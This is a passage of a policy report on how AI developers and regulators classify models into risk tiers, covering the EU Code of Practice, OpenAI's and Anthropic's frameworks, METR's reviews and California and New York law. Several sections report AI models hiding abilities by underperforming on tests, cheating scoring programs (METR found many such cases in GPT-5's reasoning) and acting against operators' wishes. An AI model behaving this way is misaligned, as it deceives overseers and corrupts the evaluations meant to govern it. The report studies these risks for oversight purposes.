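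The Code's requirement for an unreached tier means a company must always define a level of risk above the current one. OpenAI may not meet this requirement for cyber risks. Its governance framework has three cyber tiers, and Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has placed Astra at Critical, so the model seems to have reached the top of the published scale. OpenAI meets the requirement only if it has added a fourth tier or has one in the unredacted version.

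Harmful manipulation is another weak point. OpenAI publishes no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That view is scientifically reasonable, but the Code lets a company replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four specified systemic risks, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. Here too, the AI Office may have seen tiers that the public hasn't.

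Anthropic's policy also fits the Code imperfectly. The Code calls for measurable tiers, but Anthropic writes that it can't yet say very specifically in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This isn't necessarily a breach, because Anthropic uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy or go beyond it.

Signatories must also name the people responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary. That board therefore has a formal role in a process that the Preparedness Framework leaves to the chief executive and the main board. Neither document explains what would happen if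 the Irish board disagreed with them.

The Code gives legal weight to tiers that companies still write themselves. The AI Office can object that a tier is inappropriate, too vague or behind the state of the art, but it has no official scale to use instead.

### Why a company tier does not settle the legal tier

A model can legally count as a systemic-risk model while falling below every threshold in its developer's framework. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used more than six times the compute at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

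Conversely, Model Y, the hypothetical model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, might reach its developer's threshold for cyberattacks because the developer trained it unusually well. It would then need strong safeguards under the company's policy, but in practice it would stay in the Act's lower tier until the Commission designated it.

These mismatches arise because the two kinds of tier measure different things. The AI Act's tier depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, with compute as a first guess. The companies' tiers depend on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, largely regardless of how good other models are. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2030, when it may be far behind the frontier. As models improve, more of them will cross the companies' thresholds, while the Act's standard for high-impact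 capabilities will rise with the best models.

OpenAI has two frameworks that define harm differently. When it published its governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices exceed the law. The governance framework covers models subject to the EU and California rules, and it defines harm much more broadly. It includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, which is far below the level of harm that the Preparedness Framework addresses. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the governance framework without coming near a Preparedness Framework threshold.

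A provider can't rebut the presumption merely by showing that its model falls below the provider's own thresholds, because that result is weak evidence of how the model compares with the leading ones. The result might help if the provider argued instead that its model, though advanced, poses no systemic risk. Companies test for dangerous capabilities with refusals largely removed, so the results are evidence about the model rather than its safeguards, and the Commission would have less reason to disregard them. But the provider would still need evidence on the dangers its framework leaves out.

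### Whether companies should classify their own models

The best argument for letting companies assign the tier is that they can learn more about the model than outsiders can. A developer has unfinished versions of the model, a version that rarely refuses, and records of how staff use it. It can also test during training and stop a run that is going badly, whereas an outsider who gets access shortly before launch can only examine the trained model.

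Companies also have more people who can do this work than the AI Office, which has a small safety staff. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to have 100 people, and they urged the Commission to recruit in California and pay much more than governments usually do. Until that kind of hiring happens, a regulator that tried to classify every advanced model itself would probably have to copy much of the developers' analysis.

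Companies also have the advantage of speed. OpenAI concluded on a Thursday night in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The scientific panel and the AI Office could hardly have dealt with a qualified alert that fast.

These reasons support letting companies test first more strongly than they support letting them make the final decision. The Commission can already demand access to a model's weights and internal state. The Code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. If outsiders get the access they need, the developer's advantage is mostly that it has more time and staff.

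Self-classification creates a conflict of interest. A higher tier can mean a delayed launch, expensive security and annoyed customers, and the chief executive who makes the decision also answers for revenue. Advisers appointed by the leadership may hesitate to recommend a costly delay, and they can't block a release if the leadership ignores them. Outsiders may not be able to tell who does the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for them. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

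The Astra case is some evidence that a company's conflict of interest doesn't always determine how it classifies its own model. OpenAI put its model in the highest tier and held back parts of its development. But the company then decided for itself that its new safeguards were sufficient, and that decision had the largest financial stakes. It is easier for a company to report capability honestly when a high tier doesn't prevent a launch, so outside checks are probably most valuable when the company judges the remaining risk.

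Vague wording makes the conflict harder to police. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the 2025 version's clearer structure but criticises it for not stating how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to minimise risks "sufficiently", a standard it could consider met at many different levels of confidence. The post also raises concerns about the cyber thresholds. The release of Astra makes both complaints more serious, since the model's safety now depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently".

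Thresholds also differ between companies, so equally capable models can end up in different tiers. The differences are clearest for AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical tier is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, though with a different baseline and other conditions. If AI tripled the pace of research at both companies, Anthropic might well report that it had crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would not have met its fivefold test.

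The consequences would differ too. At Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's plan includes extensive logging of its AI development and an outside review of its Risk Report, but no automatic halt. A customer or government could not tell from the tiers alone which model was more dangerous or which developer was more careful.

Some variety in companies' thresholds is useful while nobody knows which are best, and adopting a single official scale too early could lock in bad thresholds. The AI Office is well placed to reduce the differences gradually because it sees all signatories' unredacted frameworks. It could ask a company with an unusually high threshold to justify it.

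Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate, with independent auditors doing some of this in the meantime. Such a system would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the proposal is partly self-interested. It is still significant because Anthropic has so much freedom to classify its own models and doesn't defend that freedom as a permanent solution.

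## How company tier decisions have been made, checked and revised

AI companies have now made enough tier decisions to show how their procedures work with real test results. In most of the important cases, the company had to decide what to do with a model that it could not show to be either safe or dangerous.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards it had never applied before, because the model might significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that it could. But the company's 2025 policy required a model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from that threshold for release under the weaker second level, and Anthropic didn't have enough evidence that Claude Opus 4's were.

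Anthropic described one of the most informative tests, a small trial, in the model's system card (the document on tests and risks that companies publish with a new model). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use a version of Opus 4 without safeguards. The first group's plans scored 25 percent on average and the second group's 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk.

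Opus 4 was below both limits, but each average score had a margin of error of 13 points. If the true scores were 12 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, the model raised scores more than sixfold. If they were 38 and 50 percent, it raised them only 1.3-fold. The trial was too small to distinguish between these cases, so Anthropic was right not to treat the result as a pass.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user and was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the model scored well on questions about laboratory work, including some from the non-profit SecureBio about virology experiments that have gone wrong. On a published test of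 this kind, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 44 percent. Such scores show that a model can answer many questions about laboratory work correctly, but not that a beginner could do the work with its help.

Both companies were cautious and still released the model, with extra safeguards such as classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The two decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a higher tier meant months of delay.

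### Ratings in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI likewise placed GPT-6 Astra in its Critical tier for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the capability. Anthropic now also rates the remaining risk from each danger in its regular Risk Reports, and two of the four ratings got worse that month.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models will act against their operators' wishes in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same report covered Model 2, an unreleased system that appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model at the time. The company said it didn't plan to release Model 2.

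In the second change, Anthropic corrected an old mistake by downgrading the verdict it had given itself in February. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The error concerned safeguards, not the models' capabilities, so better capability tests would not have caught it.

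Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. A security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the drop in confidence to saturation, meaning that the models had become too good for the company's best task-based tests. Three months later, Anthropic declared that it had crossed its threshold in this area.

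### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double, or for the company to expect it to. Anthropic's policy makes this test stricter than it first sounds:

- The new pace must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
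- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

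METR, a non-profit evaluator, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

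The public wording was correct, since 1.97 is less than two. But a difference of 1.5 percent is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so "less than two" suggested a distinction that Anthropic couldn't measure. The dispute was about how the company presented a close call. METR reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

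Anthropic changed its position in its S-1, the filing a company must make with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models.

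One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going, but they are confusing for anyone who expects a tier to belong to a model.

Basing safeguards against this danger on a forecast is sensible because faster research takes months to show up in benchmark scores. A company that waited for the scores would introduce safeguards after the acceleration they were meant to address. But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

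The choice of an S-1 may also have affected what Anthropic wrote. A company can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a voluntary policy. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration's practical effect is still unclear. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. It had already begun some of the measures it had planned for this point, including ambitious security research projects launched by April. On 2 December, the July 2026 version was still the newest on Anthropic's policy page.

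### What the evidence supports

METR also published its own estimate of the acceleration on 5 November. The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

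With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration was not real.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the old rate is 1, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of it is:

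0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Without AI's contribution, progress would then have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80 percent would easily satisfy that. The doubling is less certain, since a factor of two is well inside the interval but slightly above the central estimate. METR's conclusion is also limited to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the answer, while the policy refers to AI capabilities overall. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding without this limit, as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

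Outsiders can hardly judge the last condition, that progress must seem likely to accelerate further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent it, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

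Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public text, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimated how much faster researchers must be working. Overall progress depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance:

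rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that their own speed-up is about twelve times.

The agreement between these numbers is weak support, because the model's equal weighting is an assumption and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR has found in its own research. Still, the calculation shows why it matters what a threshold measures. A company could make its researchers several times more productive and remain well short of doubling its rate of progress.

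### What METR could see and publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. An outside reviewer who tested only released models could therefore have concluded that the company was further from its threshold than it was.

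But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its declaration five days later.

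Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would help others do the same, but it also suits the company's commercial interests. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed, so they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version.

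METR had less access or less freedom in earlier reviews. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information Anthropic supplied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
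|---|---|---|
| September: Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access for a few tests of its own | Review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| October: misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part; it made no redactions |
| November: pace of AI research | Eleven weeks of access, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |

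The veto is the most worrying of these rights because the public sees only the reviews that the company chose not to block. The November terms are better because readers at least learn that something is missing.

METR's reviews have also found plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic then prepared a revised report.

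Such reviews are a good check on how a company reasons, but they come late. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. METR also depends on the companies' permission, though not on their fees, since it had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, according to its *Updates*. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have to negotiate terms of access. The EU's AI Office has that right but few staff to use it.

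### Why evidence for a tier goes out of date

A saturated test no longer shows how far a model is below or above a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. When tests saturate, companies turn to staff surveys, expert opinion and trends. These substitutes can be weak, as METR's criticism of the Opus 4.6 survey shows.

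Anthropic had already faced this problem in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, which it judged to be below an earlier version of the research threshold. It still wrote a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a practical way to handle an uncertain tier, because the company does some of the work the higher tier would require without first having to decide whether the model belongs there.

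A low score may also be the testers' fault. When Anthropic looked back on the first year of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model. They had not always let the model reason step by step, or make several attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a task in 20 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

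1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

A company that allowed one attempt would record a score of 20 percent, but an attacker who could try ten times and recognise a success would do far better. Anthropic thought its own risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model could hide an ability by answering badly, and the company would then put it in too low a tier. It could also cheat, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, and appear more capable than it is.

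Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance and cheating in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, but the review found many cases of cheating. The method works only while models write down what they are doing in a form that people can follow. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, so the check wasn't fully independent.

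Even an accurate result describes a model only as it was when tested. Better software around the model, new tools or more computing time can raise its abilities after release. Until its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines more computation with better algorithms) or after six months of improvements in later training. A fourfold increase would take about 7.6 months at the ninefold yearly growth in the current policy's example, or about 3.8 months if ninefold growth took only half a year.

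Anthropic's Risk Reports can now be six months apart. At the doubled pace, that is enough time for another ninefold increase, which would normally take a year. A report could be badly out of date before the next one was due, although the separate analyses of unusually capable or risky models would partly make up for this.

### How companies have changed their rules

Companies revise their thresholds as well as their findings. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its wording on automated research:

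| Date | What Anthropic added or changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A new threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up the rate of effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A new test: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| April 2026 | A clarification that the doubling refers to AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity |
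| July 2026 | A clarification that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The April clarification made a large difference to anyone who had read the February threshold as being about researchers' productivity. In the simple model that Cotra uses, doubling researchers' labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, so Anthropic could have reached a productivity threshold much earlier.

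The July change matters if other things slow AI progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a year's effective growth from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Under the policy, AI has doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would otherwise have taken two years at threefold a year. But progress would not appear to have accelerated, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend gives reason to expect steady progress, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That purpose is reasonable, but the AI tools in this example are just as powerful as tools that would double the pace in an ordinary year.

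In the most disputed revision, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

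Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold:

- It has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then at least match their safety measures.

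Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too.

OpenAI's clause on competitors lets it weaken its own safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with little protection. Google has presented its recommended safeguards as measures for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. All three companies make some of their safety measures depend on what their rivals do, so a model's tier can have different consequences in different years even if the threshold stays the same.

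OpenAI and Google have also changed which dangers have thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels and listed persuasion as one of four main dangers. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The 2025 version removed the two lowest levels, defined the remaining two, High and Critical, by capability alone, and left persuasion to other company policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Google's first framework, from 2024, included a threshold for models that could gather resources and run copies of themselves. Google later replaced this with levels for models that might undermine human control, and in 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

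### Whether thresholds move when models reach them

Critics suspect that companies relax their rules when a model is about to make those rules burdensome, and the timing of some changes partly supports this. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third safety level so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Opus 4 under that level. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the timing. In 2026, two weeks after writing that it was getting harder to rule out the research threshold, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thinks its models had plausibly crossed it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds.

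The same dates also have an innocent explanation. Companies write thresholds years ahead, for models nobody has seen, and discover problems in the wording when they first have to apply it. Anthropic wrote that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It defended the 2025 change by arguing that the main danger from such a model was many users getting around its safeguards, not a few employees stealing it. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. He replied that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

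Karnofsky's reply is accurate, but he partly concedes the point. If a company can withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, outsiders can't rely on it in the cases where they most want it.

The November declaration counts against the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic declared the threshold met even though it could have defended a finding that it was still below it, since METR's central estimate was 1.9 and the company had redacted much of the other evidence. However, Anthropic had already weakened the consequences. Before February, it had promised to stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. By November, crossing one mainly meant more logging, research, testing and outside review. The evidence fits a company that is fairly honest about what its models can do but has become less willing to stop because of what it finds.

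Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by reporting its results under both the old and new wording for a year after each change. Readers would then see whether a revision affected the outcome.

### What the Code requires when rules or models change

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't stop a signatory from raising its thresholds, but it makes it harder to do so quietly. Under Measure 1.3, the company must keep its framework up to date and record in a changelog how and why the framework changed. Once it has a systemic-risk model on the market, it must also review at least every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company is following it. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the answer to either question is no. The AI Office receives the result of the review.

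Measure 7.6 applies to individual models. A signatory must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing time per answer or a serious incident can all provide such grounds. For its most capable model, the signatory must normally update the report at least every six months.

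Suppose that, a year after launch, the provider of the hypothetical Model X gives the model a tool for running laboratory software. The weights stay the same, so a rule based only on training would not cover the change. Under Measure 7.6, the provider has to consider whether its old tests still support its conclusion and run new ones if they don't. It could also conclude that its biology threshold was too low and raise it. It would then have to justify the new threshold in writing, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the justification was good enough.

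## Laws in the United States and South Korea that rely on developers to classify themselves

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that writes its own safety thresholds must defend them to a regulator. California and New York also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they leave each company to determine whether the law covers it. South Korea uses a compute test similar to theirs, and for one of its classes, a business that is unsure whether it is covered can ask the government for a ruling before launch.

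### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The AI Act defines general-purpose models in much the same way. A developer's obligations under SB 53 depend on compute and revenue.

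A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model and intends to use that much compute, so its duties can begin before the model is finished. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that company itself used.

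A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company's revenue was above that threshold. A growing start-up can become large on 1 January without changing its models.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering things like its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers have further duties:

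- They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year.
- Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

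A large developer must explain its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the framework, so it classifies itself twice, first by compute and then by capability. These thresholds have some legal force because the state can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, and a developer that materially changes the framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

Under SB 53, a company classifies its own model by checking its compute against the law's definition. Unlike in the EU, the company never has to notify the state that its model is above the compute threshold, no official can designate a model, and there is no procedure for removing a harmless model from the category. If the company gets the classification wrong, only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The penalty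 clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine under it.

The state may have trouble finding mistakes in how developers classify themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California has developers publish information that the AI Act would have them give to regulators. But transparency reports don't have to include training compute, and a company that thinks the law doesn't apply to it publishes no report.

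Employees may be a better source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. This part of the law refers to foundation models rather than frontier models, so it also covers dangers from models below the threshold. The protection applies only at companies that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold.

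By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well, but it is hard to verify because outsiders often have to guess a model's compute. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

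### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's law than it does now. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

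The final text of New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, including the 10^26 and $500 million figures. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

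The main difference for classification is that New York has a register. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so competitors, journalists and the office itself can see which developers have not filed.

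Companies register themselves, not their individual models. The registration statement mostly requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, and it doesn't require any information about compute. The office can ask for more information in the statement, and a training compute figure for each frontier model would be useful and easy to provide.

If a company doesn't file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The office would first have to establish that the company is a large frontier developer. This is the closest either state comes to an official classification, and it happens only after the alleged breach. The company could win by showing that it used less compute or earned less than the office thought, but evidence that its model was mediocre or safe would be irrelevant. The Attorney General can separately sue large developers that break the law's main duties,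 for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. That is very likely right, but formally each company has to determine for itself that the law covers it.

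New York has few staff to check how developers classify themselves. DIGIT, the state's new AI oversight office, got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, but was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

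### Federal attempts to override state law

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a group. Congress could override all of them. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). During that time, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), a description that probably covers both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties on catastrophic risk, including audits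 twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking particular models would require officials to judge them one by one, which neither state does now. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws stand.

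### South Korea's compute test and advance ruling

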